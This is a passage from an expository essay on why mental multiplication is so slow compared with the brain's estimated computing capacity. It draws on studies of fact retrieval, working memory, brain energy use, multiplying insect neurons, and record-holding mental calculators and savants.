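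Zheng and Meister would exclude much of this as variation that makes no difference to the task. Their rule works well for typing, where a keystroke that lasts 92 milliseconds instead of 91 produces the same letter. It works less well for a person who has just tripped, who may fall or stay upright because of a slight difference in how the foot moves. Regaining balance has no list of correct answers to count, so its bit rate is hard to define, but the brain still has to control the movement.

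The same difficulty affects even the tasks in the table. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) points out that much of the complexity of behaviour lies in the body, in lower levels of neural control and in feedback from movement. To press the letter *e*, a typist has to adjust many muscles to the position of the hand, but the bit rate counts only the choice of letter, which may be one bit.

Unconscious motor control does not help with mental multiplication, though, because multiplying is a conscious task. The limit of 10 bits per second is too high to explain why it is so slow. Picking out 368 × 457 from the 810,000 possible three-digit problems takes about 20 bits, and specifying the answer takes no more than that. At 10 bits per second, a person could take in the problem in two seconds and report the answer in another two, which leaves 36 of the 40 seconds for working it out. Averaged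 over the full 40 seconds, the answer amounts to at most half a bit per second, a twentieth of the typist's rate.

### Why a few bits can take a lot of computation

The number of bits in an answer does not limit the work needed to find it. A program that tests whether a number is prime outputs one bit, yes or no, whether it runs for a microsecond or a year. Conversely, copying a film from one disk to another moves billions of bits but requires hardly any arithmetic.

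A machine can do a lot of computation and still output few bits per second. Deep Blue examined 36 billion chess positions in three minutes, then chose one of perhaps 30 legal moves, which carries about 5 bits. Its output was therefore less than 0.03 bits per second, several hundred times slower than a typist's. Language models also do a lot of computation for little output, since engineers know exactly how much goes into each word and a word carries only a few bits.

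Recognising objects is a fairer comparison with the brain. Zheng and Meister mention AlexNet, an early network that used 650,000 artificial neurons to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, reducing 1.2 million bits per image to 10. They wanted to show how little hardware the task needs, but the example also shows how much computation a few bits of output can require. EfficientNet-B2, the later network in Carlsmith's estimate, uses about 10^9 FLOPs to produce the same 10 bits, or 100 million FLOPs per bit. Most of that computation goes into discarding irrelevant information, such as lighting, angle and background.

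The brain's 10^14 operations per bit are still a million times more than the network's 10^8 FLOPs. Some of the difference may be work that the bit rate doesn't measure, such as keeping balance or seeing things the person doesn't act on, and some may be waste. We can't use the bit rate to work out how much of each there is, because it would be the same either way.

Another of Zheng and Meister's calculations gives sceptics better support, because it concerns the synapses that the estimates count. The brain has about 10^14 synapses, and each can store about 5 bits in its strength, for a total of roughly 50 terabytes. But someone who absorbed information at a memory champion's pace, day and night for 100 years, would take in less than 4 gigabytes, and the genome adds less than 1 gigabyte. The brain therefore has room for about 10,000 times as much information as it could receive from these two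 sources. If most synapses store nothing that the brain needs, perhaps most of the spikes that cross them are unnecessary too.

That last step does not follow, because a small amount of information can specify a large amount of useful machinery. The human retina contains many millions of neurons but only about 100 types, and each type repeats the same wiring across the visual field, so a description of one patch nearly describes them all. But each patch receives a different part of the image, and removing most of them would leave the person mostly blind. Image-recognition networks do the same, applying one small set of weights at thousands of places in a photograph.

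It is less clear that this defence works for the parts of the brain that plan and decide, where researchers have found no such map of the outside world. Zheng and Meister suggest, in what they call a very speculative idea, that the prefrontal cortex might contain thousands of small modules, each for a different task, and the connections needed to switch between them. Everyday life requires constant switching between small tasks, and making tea alone involves about 45 of them. Most modules would then contribute nothing to multiplication, or to any other single task, even though a person needs all of them over a day. Experiments would have trouble detecting this arrangement because most give an animal the same simple choice repeatedly, which would use only a few modules.

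## What the brain does during a mental multiplication, and what it costs in energy

If most of the brain contributes nothing to a multiplication, it could be idle, busy with other things, or working hard on the problem to little effect. Psychologists have timed the stages of mental arithmetic, and physiologists have measured how much energy the brain uses during it. Their results show that the brain is not idle, but not how much of its activity serves the calculation.

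### Recalling 8 × 7

The first line of 368 × 457 begins with 8 × 7, which adults usually recall from memory. *Representation of Multiplication Facts* describes the leading account of this recall, the triple-code model of the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues. In this model, people represent the size of a number on a kind of mental line but store products as verbal associations learned by rote. They can therefore get from "seven eights" to "fifty-six" without thinking about how large 56 is.

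The evidence that people store products as phrases is mixed. Zimmerman and colleagues recorded thousands of answers with a phone app and found that Spanish speakers were quicker at products that rhyme, such as "seis por cuatro es veinticuatro" (six times four is twenty-four). But in *Arithmetic in two languages*, bilingual adults judging whether products were correct took slightly longer in the language they had learned multiplication in (1.05 seconds versus 1.01). We would expect the opposite if they had stored the products as phrases in that language.

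The same adults took 0.89 seconds on average for small products and 1.17 seconds for large ones. Producing an answer takes longer than checking one, and the app's times also include reading the problem and typing. Zimmerman and colleagues fitted a straight line to them, which starts at 2.4 seconds and rises by 35 milliseconds for each unit of the product. Errors rise too:

| Problem | Time, including typing | Error rate |
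|---|---|---|
| 2 × 3 | 2.6 seconds | 3% |
| 3 × 7 | 3.1 seconds | 6% |
| 7 × 8 | 4.4 seconds | 13% |
| 7 × 7 | 2.7 seconds | 6% |

The last row comes from a separate line fitted to problems that multiply a number by itself, which people find easier. People also answer problems involving 5 about 0.3 seconds faster than the size of the problem predicts. A curve that flattens out fits the data better than a straight line, so the time given for 7 × 8 may be somewhat too high.

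Researchers still disagree about why larger products take longer. *The neural bases of the multiplication problem-size effect across countries* gives two possible explanations, that schoolchildren practise them less and that they bring more wrong answers to mind. About 43% of the errors on the app were answers to a neighbouring problem in the times table, such as answering 6 × 8 with 42, which is 6 × 7, instead of 48.

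Zimmerman and colleagues favour a model in which neighbouring answers can help as well as hinder. A product is easier to recall if it shares a tens digit or a units digit with its neighbours. The neighbours of 3 × 7 = 21 are 14, 18, 24 and 28, and two of them also begin with 2. The neighbours of 7 × 8 = 56 are 48, 49, 63 and 64, none of which begins with 5 or ends in 6.

Interference can also come from further away in the table. *Automatic activation of the shared-digit network* (Sapir-Yogev and Ashkenazi, 2025) reports that a single-digit problem automatically activates every other one that shares a digit with it. For 7 × 8, that means 14 of the other 35 products of the digits 2 to 9. Long multiplication makes the interference worse because consecutive problems share a digit, as when 8 × 7 is followed by 6 × 7 and then 3 × 7. If the brain activates 15 facts to retrieve one, the wasted effort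 accounts for a factor of only about 15 in a gap of more than 10^15.

### Carrying and keeping track

After recalling 56 and 42, the person has to add the carried 5 to the 42. Even an addition this simple seems to have stages. In *Finger Tracking Reveals the Covert Stages of Mental Arithmetic*, Pinheiro-Chagas, Dotan and colleagues (2017) tracked the fingers of adults pointing to the answers to single-digit additions and subtractions on a number line. The finger first headed for the larger number in the problem, then slowly veered toward the answer, by an amount that depended on the smaller number.

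Working memory holds the results of each step. In the standard model, it has a phonological loop that holds words and sounds, a sketchpad for images and positions, and a central executive that directs attention and changes what the other parts hold. Psychologists test which parts arithmetic needs by having people calculate while doing a second task that occupies one part. *The multicomponent model of working memory fifty years on* concludes that mental arithmetic depends mainly on the executive and the loop, and that carrying puts more load on both.

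Multiplying 368 × 457 mentally overloads this store. By the last digit product, 3 × 4, a person who has kept a running total must remember its five digits (20,976), the last two digits of the current line (72) and a carried 2. That is eight digits, even if the problem stays in view. Someone who has not yet added the first two lines together must remember eleven. Most adults can repeat back only about seven digits, even when they aren't calculating at the same time.

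Remembering digits may be less of a problem than changing them. Han and colleagues also had the adults in their multiplication study memorise digits in several boxes and then apply changes such as −4 or +1 to them. People who did this well also multiplied more accurately (a correlation of 0.62), but memory for letters or for the positions of dots did not predict accuracy. Because the updating task involves arithmetic, the correlation might only reflect skill at arithmetic. In a second experiment, with 53 people, the researchers therefore included a task without numbers, in which people imagined a dot moving a quarter turn around a box. Performance on this task also predicted multiplication accuracy (0.47), but only on the harder problems. A task that required people to remember the larger of two new digits did not predict accuracy.

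One difference between these tasks is that the dot's new position depends on its old one, whereas a new pair of digits replaces the previous pair. Carrying is like moving the dot, because the person has to use a remembered number to produce the next one. The correlations fit the pattern of errors, but they don't prove that this ability limits multiplication. Accuracy fell from 96% on two-digit by one-digit problems to 78% on two-digit by two-digit problems in the best third of the first group, and from 86% to 40% in the weakest third.

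At the app's error rates, a person working out 368 × 457 would recall all nine digit products correctly only 47% of the time, although some of those errors must be typing slips. But if each product takes about a second, recall takes only nine of the 40 seconds. Additions, carries and keeping track take the other 31.

### Why the steps run one at a time

None of the nine digit products depends on any other, so a brain with parallel hardware could in principle recall them all at once, but people do not seem able to. When Alan Turing set out the theory of computation in 1936, he modelled his idealised machine on a person calculating. Lecture slides from the Collège de France (2006) list his assumptions about the mind, including that only one mental object is in awareness at a time and that people carry out complex operations by consciously performing a series of elementary ones.

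*The cognitive architecture for chaining of two mental operations* (Sackur and Dehaene, 2009) tested this idea with a very short calculation. Participants saw a digit, added or subtracted two, and decided whether the result was larger or smaller than five. The two operations ran roughly in sequence, but the comparison started before the arithmetic had finished, and it started with the original digit instead of the result. For example, when adding two to 4, people begin by comparing 4 with five, even though the correct result, 6, falls on the other side of five.

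Participants could also perform each operation alone on a digit shown too briefly for them to notice, but they could not chain the two. Sackur and Dehaene concluded that chaining operations is slow, effortful and imperfect, and that it depends on conscious control.

Passing the result of one mental step to the next takes time. Fan, Singh and colleagues (2011), in *The cost of serially chaining two cognitive operations*, compared pairs of tasks in which the second needed the result of the first with pairs of independent tasks. People are slower when they do any two tasks in quick succession, but having to pass on a result slowed them further and made their times more variable.

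To explain why a brain made of parallel parts works in serial steps, Zylberberg, Dehaene and colleagues (2011) proposed in *The human Turing machine* that each step has a parallel stage and then a serial one. Huge numbers of neurons first process the available information simultaneously. Groups of neurons then gather evidence for different possible next actions, and the first group to reach a threshold determines which action happens. That action changes what the sensory and memory neurons represent, and the cycle begins again. In multiplication, one action might be to add the carried digit, and the next to move one place to the left.

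An earlier simulation shows how the serial stage might arise. In *The Brain's Router*, Zylberberg, Fernández Slezak and colleagues (2010) connected populations of 80 to 640 simulated neurons into two sensory systems, a set of responses and a "router" between them. The router lets the network link any stimulus to any response according to the current instructions, without growing new connections. When two stimuli arrived 100 milliseconds apart, the sensory neurons processed both at once, but the network held the second in memory until the router had finished with the first. People show the same delay, and the simulation matched both the average and the spread of their response times.

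This is good evidence that a router could cause the delay, but weaker evidence that the brain has one. The designers built in the competition that makes the network do tasks one at a time, and they simulated only two tasks, whereas people can learn thousands. *A neuronal device for the control of multi-step computations* (Zylberberg, Paz and colleagues, 2013) describes a later model in which neurons can also store a value under a name, as in x = 5, and retrieve it later. The researchers tried it on simplified arithmetic, which is much easier than long multiplication.

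Zylberberg and colleagues estimate that each of these chained steps takes 100 to 500 milliseconds. The 25 arithmetic steps of 368 × 457 would therefore take 2.5 to 12.5 seconds if each needed only one cycle of the router. Forty seconds allows 80 to 400 cycles, or about 3 to 16 per arithmetic step. That seems reasonable, since adding a carry involves finding the right digit, recalling the carry, adding it, storing the result and moving to the next place.

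Doing the steps one at a time explains little of the gap. If a person could do all 25 steps at once, in the 1.6 seconds that one step takes, the gap would shrink only 25-fold, to about 6 × 10^13.

### Which parts of the brain take part

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) detects changes in blood oxygen that accompany neural activity. In *Impaired Arithmetic Fact Retrieval in an Adult with Developmental Dyscalculia*, a comparison group of ordinary adults showed more activity in a network mostly on the left side of the brain when multiplying than when doing a control task. The network included the intraparietal sulcus and angular gyrus, toward the back of the brain, and several areas in the frontal lobes. Han and colleagues cite evidence that the left angular gyrus helps retrieve multiplication facts, while harder calculations also require the frontal areas.

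*Add, subtract and multiply* (Istomina and Arsalidou, 2024) pooled many such fMRI experiments on addition, subtraction and multiplication and found a wider network. All three operations activated frontal and parietal areas that support attention and working memory, along with the insula and cingulate cortex, which lie deeper in the brain. An earlier analysis described in the paper also linked multiplication to visual and temporal areas, the thalamus and the cerebellum.

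Multiplication therefore involves many regions, which fits Moravec's description of large visual and motor systems working hard on each digit better than his image of a small ripple on a deep pool. But fMRI can't show how much of each region's activity serves the calculation. Researchers usually subtract activity during a control task, such as naming digits, from activity during arithmetic. This removes whatever the two tasks share, including most of the work of seeing the digits. The resulting map shows where activity changed, and a change of a few percent can be enough for a region to appear on it.

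### How much harder does the brain work?

In *The Effect of Mental Arithmetic on Cerebral Circulation and Metabolism*, Sokoloff, Mangold and colleagues (1955) tested whether thinking takes extra energy. They measured the whole brain's oxygen use in 13 young men, first at rest and then during 15 minutes of mental arithmetic. The men breathed nitrous oxide through a mask so the researchers could calculate blood flow through the brain. Because the men couldn't speak, every problem had an answer from one to five, which they showed on their fingers. One man became too anxious to answer even the simplest problems, and the researchers left him out of the analysis.

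The brain used the same amount of oxygen during arithmetic as at rest, 4.0 cubic centimetres per minute for every 100 grams of tissue. The men were doing something different during the arithmetic, since their brain waves became faster and weaker and their pulses rose from 73 to 78 beats per minute.

Sokoloff and colleagues considered several explanations for the lack of a measured rise. Thought might require no additional energy, or the brain might use its energy more efficiently while thinking. Increases in some areas might cancel decreases in others, or the neurons doing the arithmetic might be too small a part of the brain for a whole-brain measurement to detect. Anxiety may also have hidden a small rise, because the men were nervous about the test beforehand. Another group of young men at rest used only 3.3 cubic centimetres of oxygen. That is roughly 15 watts, compared with 19 for the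 men who took the test, assuming a 1.4-kilogram brain and about 20 joules per cubic centimetre of oxygen.

Later measurements support the idea of increases in some areas and decreases in others. *The metabolic costs of cognition* (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025), a review of this research, reports that glucose use rises in the regions a task needs and falls, relative to the rest of the brain, in the "default mode" regions, which are more active when people are at rest. It estimates that goal-directed thought uses only about 5% more energy than rest, and that the whole brain uses about 17 watts. One study in the review found that most of the change came when people switched from resting to an easy task, so harder problems make little difference. The neurologist Marcus Raichle has long argued that most of the brain's energy goes to activity unrelated to the current task.

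A resting brain is still very active, however. In grey matter, which contains the neurons' cell bodies and most of their synapses, about 70% of the energy is used for signalling. The rest maintains the cells and keeps them ready to fire. Jamadar and colleagues suggest that some background activity helps with things like consolidating memories, and that some lets the brain respond quickly when a task begins. They expect, on theoretical grounds, that a quieter brain would be slow to start a task.

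The 5% rise gives one way to estimate how much of the brain works on a multiplication. If signalling uses 50% to 70% of the brain's total energy, and all of the extra energy is used for signalling, the number of signals increases by 7% to 10%. At the upper estimate, 10% of 10^15 operations per second for 1.6 seconds is 1.6 × 10^14 operations per arithmetic step. Counting only the additional activity therefore makes the gap about ten times smaller.

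The true share could be larger than the rise suggests if the brain redirects activity already under way, because the calculation would then use more neurons without using more energy. It could be smaller if part of the rise comes from effort, nervousness and moving the fingers, as we would also expect from Moravec's remark about suppressing other mental activity. Measurements of total energy cannot separate these effects.

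### The same multiplication in joules

Comparing the energy used by brains and chips doesn't require counting the brain's operations. A watt is one joule per second, so a brain running at 20 watts, a common round figure, uses 800 joules to multiply 368 × 457 in 40 seconds. A V100 chip draws up to about 300 watts. At its full speed of about 10^14 FLOP/s, it uses 3 picojoules (3 × 10^-12 joules) per FLOP. The brain therefore uses about 2.7 × 10^14 times as much energy as the chip on the same multiplication.

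If we exclude the energy that keeps the rest of the brain running and count only the 5% rise above rest, the brain uses 1 watt for 40 seconds, or 40 joules. The ratio is still 1.3 × 10^13.

But the chip's 3 picojoules leave out a great deal. Fetching each new pair of numbers from main memory slows the chip to at most 1.5 × 10^11 multiplications per second, so each one then costs about 2 nanojoules, more than 600 times as much. Somebody also has to enter the problem and read the answer. A solar pocket calculator runs on about a ten-thousandth of a watt, and a laptop on perhaps 20 watts, as much as a brain. If typing the problem takes five seconds, the ratios look very different:

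| Energy used by the person | Energy used by the machine | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Whole brain, 800 joules | One FLOP at full speed, 3 picojoules | 2.7 × 10^14 |
| Rise above rest, 40 joules | One FLOP at full speed, 3 picojoules | 1.3 × 10^13 |
| Rise above rest, 40 joules | One multiplication with memory access, 2 nanojoules | 2 × 10^10 |
| Whole brain, 800 joules | Pocket calculator for 5 seconds, 0.5 millijoules | 1.6 million |
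| Whole brain, 800 joules | Laptop for 5 seconds, 100 joules | 8 |

The laptop does so badly because the comparison includes all the energy it uses, nearly all of which goes to running its screen and waiting for the next key press. The first row is the least fair comparison because it sets all the energy the brain uses in 40 seconds against the energy of a single operation inside a chip. The second and third rows compare the energy used for the calculation itself more fairly, and they still show a ratio of at least ten billion.

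None of these ratios depends on how many operations per second the brain performs. Lowering that estimate reduces the number of operations in the 40 seconds, but it makes each of them more expensive by the same factor:

| Credited capacity (operations per second) | Operations in 40 seconds | Energy per operation | Total energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^17 | 4 × 10^18 | 2 × 10^-16 joules | 800 joules |
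| 10^15 | 4 × 10^16 | 2 × 10^-14 joules | 800 joules |
| 10^10 | 4 × 10^11 | 2 × 10^-9 joules | 800 joules |

During a mental multiplication, the brain uses trillions of times as much energy as the multiplication needs, whatever it uses that energy for. An estimate that the brain performs 4 × 10^16 operations while working out a product that needs only one therefore can't be rejected just because the gap is so large.

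The energy figures do not support the estimate either. A sceptic can say that the brain performs few useful operations and uses a lot of energy on each, as in the bottom row of the table. Jamadar and colleagues call the brain remarkably energy-efficient for its computational power, and note that a large computing cluster uses about 2 megawatts, more than 100,000 times as much as the brain. But the brain's lower power use shows that it is efficient only if it does a comparable amount of computation, which sceptics dispute.

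The brain's power hardly changes from one task to another, so the energy it uses on a task depends mostly on how long the task takes. In the tenth of a second a person takes to recognise an image, the whole brain uses 2 joules. The image-recognition network in Carlsmith's estimate needs 10^9 FLOPs per image, and a V100 running at full speed uses about 3 millijoules to perform them. The brain therefore uses nearly 700 times as much energy as the chip to recognise an image, and 2.7 × 10^14 times as much to multiply.

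## Whether the brain's own multiplications can be put to use: single neurons, expert calculators and savants

Animals' brains constantly multiply signals, even though people multiply written numbers slowly. If the brain has a large capacity for arithmetic that people cannot reach, it should contain neurons that multiply, and long training should bring some of that capacity into use. Biologists know how certain insect neurons combine two signals into something like a product, and people who compete in mental arithmetic show how far training can improve calculation.

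### Two neurons that multiply

In each half of a locust's brain, a large neuron known as the lobula giant movement detector fires as an object approaches. Its firing depends on the angle that the object fills in the locust's view (θ) and on how fast that angle is growing (θ′). *Memristor-based biomimetic compound eye for real-time collision detection* gives a formula that fits the neuron's behaviour, in which α is a constant:

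**firing rate = θ′ × exp(−αθ)**

Fabrizio Gabbiani and colleagues proposed in 2002 that the neuron computes this product by adding. Some inputs excite it in proportion to the logarithm of θ′, and others inhibit it in proportion to θ, so its voltage follows log θ′ − αθ. The firing rate rises exponentially with the voltage, so it follows exp(log θ′ − αθ), which equals θ′ × exp(−αθ). *A biophysical account of multiplication by a single neuron* (Groschner, Malis and colleagues, 2022) compares this to a slide rule, which multiplies numbers by adding lengths proportional to their logarithms.

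The product is useful to the locust because it peaks at the same angular size however fast the object is moving. If α is 4, the peak comes when the object fills about 28 degrees of the view, which for an object 10 centimetres wide happens at a distance of 20 centimetres. *Non-Linear Neuronal Responses as an Emergent Property of Afferent Networks* argues that the multiplication could arise in the network that supplies the neuron's inputs rather than inside the neuron.

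The evidence that a single cell can multiply is better in the fruit fly, whose T4 neurons respond to bright edges moving in a particular direction. According to a long-standing theory, a motion detector delays the signal from one point in the view, then multiplies it by the signal from a neighbouring point. The delay makes the two signals coincide only if the motion is in the right direction. Groschner and colleagues tested this theory by recording the voltages of T4 neurons and their inputs in living flies.

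The T4 cell receives input from a neuron called Mi9, which is active in the dark and holds open channels in the T4 cell's membrane. Current escapes through these channels, so the cell's other inputs have little effect. An edge moving in the cell's preferred direction silences Mi9 first. The cell's resistance then rises to about 147% of its starting value, so the excitation that arrives next changes the voltage more than it otherwise would.

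This mechanism only approximates multiplication. In Groschner and colleagues' model, the cell's voltage is an average of the voltages toward which its inputs pull it, weighted by each input's strength. With their voltages and round numbers for the strengths, silencing Mi9 alone raises the cell's voltage by 4 millivolts, and excitation alone raises it by 13. Both together raise it by 26, more than the sum of 17. A true multiplier would not respond to either one alone.

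The flies depend on this imperfect product. When the researchers blocked the gene for the channels in T4 cells, the response to edges moving 60 degrees away from the preferred direction rose from 73% to 90% of the maximum. When they blocked the gene in both these cells and a related type, the flies turned too far in response to moving bright edges and could no longer keep a dark bar in front of them as they walked.

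### Why such neurons cannot help with 368 × 457

In theory, locating sounds and converting positions relative to the eyes into positions relative to the head also require multiplication. People do both, so human brains probably contain neurons that multiply too. But the inputs of such neurons are fixed. A T4 cell multiplies changes in brightness at neighbouring points, and the fly has no way to send it two numbers, such as 8 and 7, instead. If the fly were shown written digits, the cell would detect only their edges.

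A neuron's answers would also be too imprecise. To give the whole product of 368 and 457, it would need to be accurate to about one part in 340,000. Von Neumann allowed nerve signals only two or three digits of precision. That is enough for steering, since a fly that misjudges its speed by a few percent can correct itself a moment later.

Neurons that multiply support the view that the brain does useful computation its owner can't redirect, but they hardly change the estimates of how much it computes. If each of the brain's 100 billion neurons formed one product every 10 milliseconds, the total would be 10^13 multiplications per second, only 1% of the 10^15 operations per second already attributed to the brain.

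### What the fastest calculators reach

Training might still enable other neurons to do arithmetic on written numbers. The best evidence on how much training helps comes from contests in which people multiply two eight-digit numbers, such as 12,345,678 × 98,765,432.

Multiplying two 8-digit numbers by the school method takes 64 digit products, 56 additions of carries within the lines, and about 80 more steps to add up the eight lines. The total is about 200 steps, compared with 25 for 368 × 457. Guinness World Records' *Fastest time to mentally multiply two 8-digit numbers (set of 10)* lists Aaryan Shukla of India, who solved ten problems in 2 minutes 35.41 seconds in December 2024, or 15.5 seconds per problem and about 13 steps per second. World Mental Calculation reported Marc Jornet Sanz's 2018 record as 2 minutes 49.85 seconds, so the time fell by less than a tenth in six years.

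People multiply more slowly when they lose points for errors. World Mental Calculation's *Mental Calculation World Cup 2024* (2024) reports that Shukla, then 14, also won the multiplication event, with 28 correct answers in ten minutes and three points deducted for wrong ones. World Mental Calculation's *Memoriad 2024* (2024) describes a larger contest two months later, where Shashank Jain beat 56 other entrants by solving ten problems without an error in 218.47 seconds.

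Problems of other sizes give similar rates. Guinness World Records also credits Shukla with doing ten multiplications of five-digit numbers in 51.69 seconds, and World Mental Calculation's *Mental Calculation World Cup 2022* (2022) reports that he multiplied two 20-digit numbers in 1 minute 45 seconds.

| Problem | Seconds per problem | Digit products per second | Arithmetic steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|
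| 368 × 457, untrained adult | 40 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Two 5-digit numbers, record | 5.2 | 4.8 | about 16 |
| Two 8-digit numbers, record | 15.5 | 4.1 | about 13 |
| Two 8-digit numbers, World Cup 2024 winner | 21.4 | 3.0 | about 9 |
| Two 20-digit numbers, record | 105 | 3.8 | about 12 |

Addition is not much faster. According to *Memory and Mental Calculation World Records*, Ramon Abella Villa added 100 single digits in an average of 14.71 seconds in 2019, including the time to write down the answer. That is fewer than seven additions per second, or about ten steps per second if each carry into the tens counts as a separate step.

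Very few people reach these rates. According to the official scores in *Mental Calculation World Cup*, 18 of the 33 entrants in the 2024 multiplication event scored two points or fewer, even in the better of their two rounds. Two correct answers in ten minutes is about 0.7 steps per second, hardly faster than an untrained adult, although getting 200 steps in a row right is far beyond most people.

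According to MacTutor's *Memory, mental arithmetic and mathematics*, von Neumann could multiply two eight-digit numbers in his head with little effort, though stories about his calculating have probably become exaggerated with retelling. The article does not give his calculation times.

### How they do it

Most World Cup competitors use some form of criss-cross multiplication, which works out the answer one column at a time. For 368 × 457 it goes like this:

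1. **Units:** 8 × 7 = 56. Write 6 and carry 5.
2. **Tens:** 6 × 7 + 8 × 5 = 82, and the carried 5 makes 87. Write 7 and carry 8.
3. **Hundreds:** 3 × 7 + 6 × 5 + 8 × 4 = 83, and the carried 8 makes 91. Write 1 and carry 9.
4. **Thousands:** 3 × 5 + 6 × 4 = 39, and the carried 9 makes 48. Write 8 and carry 4.
5. **Ten-thousands:** 3 × 4 = 12, and the carried 4 makes 16. Write 16.

The method needs the same nine single-digit multiplications as the school method but takes less memory. The running total never exceeds two digits here, or three with eight-digit numbers, and a competitor can forget each digit of the answer after writing it down. Someone using the school method without paper has to remember eight to eleven digits by the end.

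Memorising a larger multiplication table would reduce the number of products needed. A person who knew every product of two numbers up to 99 could split each eight-digit number into four two-digit blocks and multiply two eight-digit numbers with 16 products instead of 64. But the table would have 4,851 entries, compared with 36 for the digits 2 to 9. A table up to 999 would have about half a million entries and would reduce the number of products only to nine.

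Rieznik, Lebedev and Sigman (2017) point out in *Dazzled by the Mystery of Mentalism* that tables are more practical for other feats. One prodigy gave the third and fourth digits of large powers, which someone could do by memorising 990 two-digit numbers. Finding the sine of a whole number of degrees to ten digits might need only 91 memorised numbers. Rieznik and colleagues complain that researchers often measure such performances without finding out which shortcuts the performer used. They also claim that practically anyone could match these performers with some practice, but that is hard to reconcile with the low scores of most World Cup entrants.

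Experts probably combine steps as well. In the model Zylberberg and colleagues proposed, each consciously chained step takes 100 to 500 milliseconds, so at most 155 fit into 15.5 seconds. The record holder completes the equivalent of 200 arithmetic steps in that time. If the model is right, the expert does in one step some of what a beginner does in two or more, such as recalling a product and then adding it to the total.

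### Scans of experts and the mental abacus

Rüdiger Gamm, a German calculator born in 1971, is known for reciting large powers. At the 2008 World Cup he recited 81^100, which has 191 digits, in about two and a half minutes. He can't have worked it out in that time, because just squaring 81^50 would have taken more than 4,600 digit products, or nearly 19 minutes at the record rate of 4.1 per second.

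In a 2001 study, Mauro Pesenti and colleagues used positron emission tomography, which tracks blood flow in the brain, to compare Gamm with non-experts during complex calculation and the recall of simple arithmetic facts. When calculating, Gamm used right prefrontal and medial temporal areas that the non-experts did not. These areas help store and retrieve long-term memories. The researchers concluded that Gamm could keep intermediate results in long-term memory and so avoid the limits of working memory.

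*Effective Connectivity Reveals Strategy Differences in an Expert Calculator*, a later study of a person who calculates the weekday of any date, found something similar. The dates the expert had practised most engaged right medial frontal and medial temporal areas, while less familiar dates produced a different pattern. The pattern varied with practice within one person, which suggests that training produced it, but each study describes only one expert.

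Users of a mental abacus calculate with images. The Japanese abacus, or soroban, has a column for each decimal place, with one bead worth five and others worth one each. Students learn to calculate with a real abacus, then imagine one and move its beads in their minds. If the visual system is as capable as Moravec believed, this is a promising way to use it for arithmetic.

Michael Frank and David Barner tested students of the mental abacus technique in Gujarat, India. *Cognitive novelties, informational form, and structural-causal explanations* describes the training there as a three-year after-school course. Their 2012 study had 38 subjects, according to *A comparison of mental arithmetic performance in time and frequency domains*. It suggested that users store each column of the abacus as a separate unit in visual working memory, with the arrangement of its beads as detail within the unit.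 People can hold only three or four such units at a time, so a user can't picture a ten-digit number all at once.

Two other kinds of evidence support the role of imagery. Hatano and colleagues had 54 abacus operators of varying skill remember digits while doing a second task. The more skilled they were, the less a spoken task disrupted their memory and the more a visual one did. *Abacus in the Brain* describes a skilled user who lost her mental abacus after a stroke in the right frontal and parietal lobes. Researchers scanned her 6 and 13 months after the stroke to follow her recovery.

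Imagery makes people fast, but only within the range of other experts. Priyanshi Somani, a mental abacus user, won the 2010 World Cup, where the addition event required ten sums of ten ten-digit numbers in under three minutes. Shukla set a record of 78.08 seconds for the same task in 2024. Each sum needs 90 digit additions and about nine carries, so even the record is only about 13 steps per second, the same as for multiplication. Using the visual system this way helps people hold numbers in mind, but they still change them a few digits at a time.

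### Do savants have access to hidden arithmetic?

In 1999 Allan Snyder and John Mitchell proposed that everyone's brain can do whole-number arithmetic extremely quickly, but that most people have no conscious access to this ability. In their view, savants, who have an outstanding skill alongside autism or another mental disability, do have access. If this were true, people would multiply slowly only because they can't consciously use a fast ability they already have.

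Snyder (2009) generalizes the argument in *Explaining and inducing savant skills*, proposing that the brain normally suppresses raw information once it has found a meaning or label for it, and that savants lack some of this suppression. Snyder's main evidence is that savant skills often appear in young children without training, and sometimes suddenly in adults after a brain injury or the onset of dementia.

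Snyder and colleagues also tried to produce such skills by using magnetic pulses to suppress activity in the left anterior temporal lobe, which stores the meanings of words and objects. Twelve people saw between 50 and 150 items on a screen for 1.5 seconds and estimated how many there were. Ten of them did better immediately after the pulses, and eight of those ten got worse again within an hour. None of the eight showed the same pattern after a sham treatment.

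Estimating a quantity at a glance is the closest of Snyder's experiments to arithmetic. The others tested drawing, proofreading and false memories. But estimation is still quite different from multiplication, because neurons might make approximate judgements directly, whereas multiplication needs exact digits. Snyder acknowledged that the hypothesis "remains to be proven" and that independent researchers needed to repeat the experiments.

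Direct comparisons of savants with other people do not support the idea that savants draw on hidden arithmetic in the brain. *Savant syndrome has a distinct psychological profile in autism* reports a mental arithmetic test given before the main experiment to 58 people: autistic savants, autistic people without savant skills, and a control group. All three groups averaged just over 19 correct answers and took about seven seconds per problem, with no significant differences. The test could have missed a rare lightning calculator, because only five of the savants reported a skill in mathematics.

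The famous savant cases are hard to verify. The neurologist Oliver Sacks described autistic twins who exchanged prime numbers for fun, but *Are prime numbers special?* notes that some of their numbers were too large for the table he used to check them. The same paper describes Michael, a young autistic man who was 70% accurate on a prime-number task for numbers above 10,000, while a mathematically trained person was slower and 40% accurate. Michael's performance is impressive, but he should not have been wrong 30% of the time if he had access to exact calculations in his brain.

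Snyder disagrees with Rieznik and colleagues about Daniel Tammet, a savant famous for his calculating and for reciting 22,514 digits of pi. Snyder called Tammet a "Rosetta stone" because, unlike most savants, he can describe what he experiences. Rieznik and colleagues favour a simpler explanation, memorisation, based on Ronald Doerfler's analysis of Tammet dividing 13 by 97. The decimal digits of any fraction with denominator 97 repeat the same cycle of 96 digits, starting at different places, so a person who has memorised the cycle can recite any of them. Someone reciting from memory would probably slow down between chunks, and Doerfler found that Tammet did.

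Contest times also show no sign of a hidden multiplier. A circuit of neurons that worked on all the digits at once could finish in a fraction of a second and would take only slightly longer for longer numbers. In the records, going from 5-digit numbers to 20-digit numbers multiplies the number of digit products by 16 and the time by 20, as we would expect if people work through the digit products a few at a time. These calculators are not savants, but no verified savant performance comes near the speed that such a circuit would allow.

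### How much of the gap practice recovers

The record holder, at 13 steps per second, is about 20 times faster than the adult who takes 40 seconds to multiply 368 by 457. This reduces the gap from 1.6 × 10^15 to about 8 × 10^13, so practice and whatever talent the record holder started with together close 1.3 of the roughly 15 orders of magnitude.

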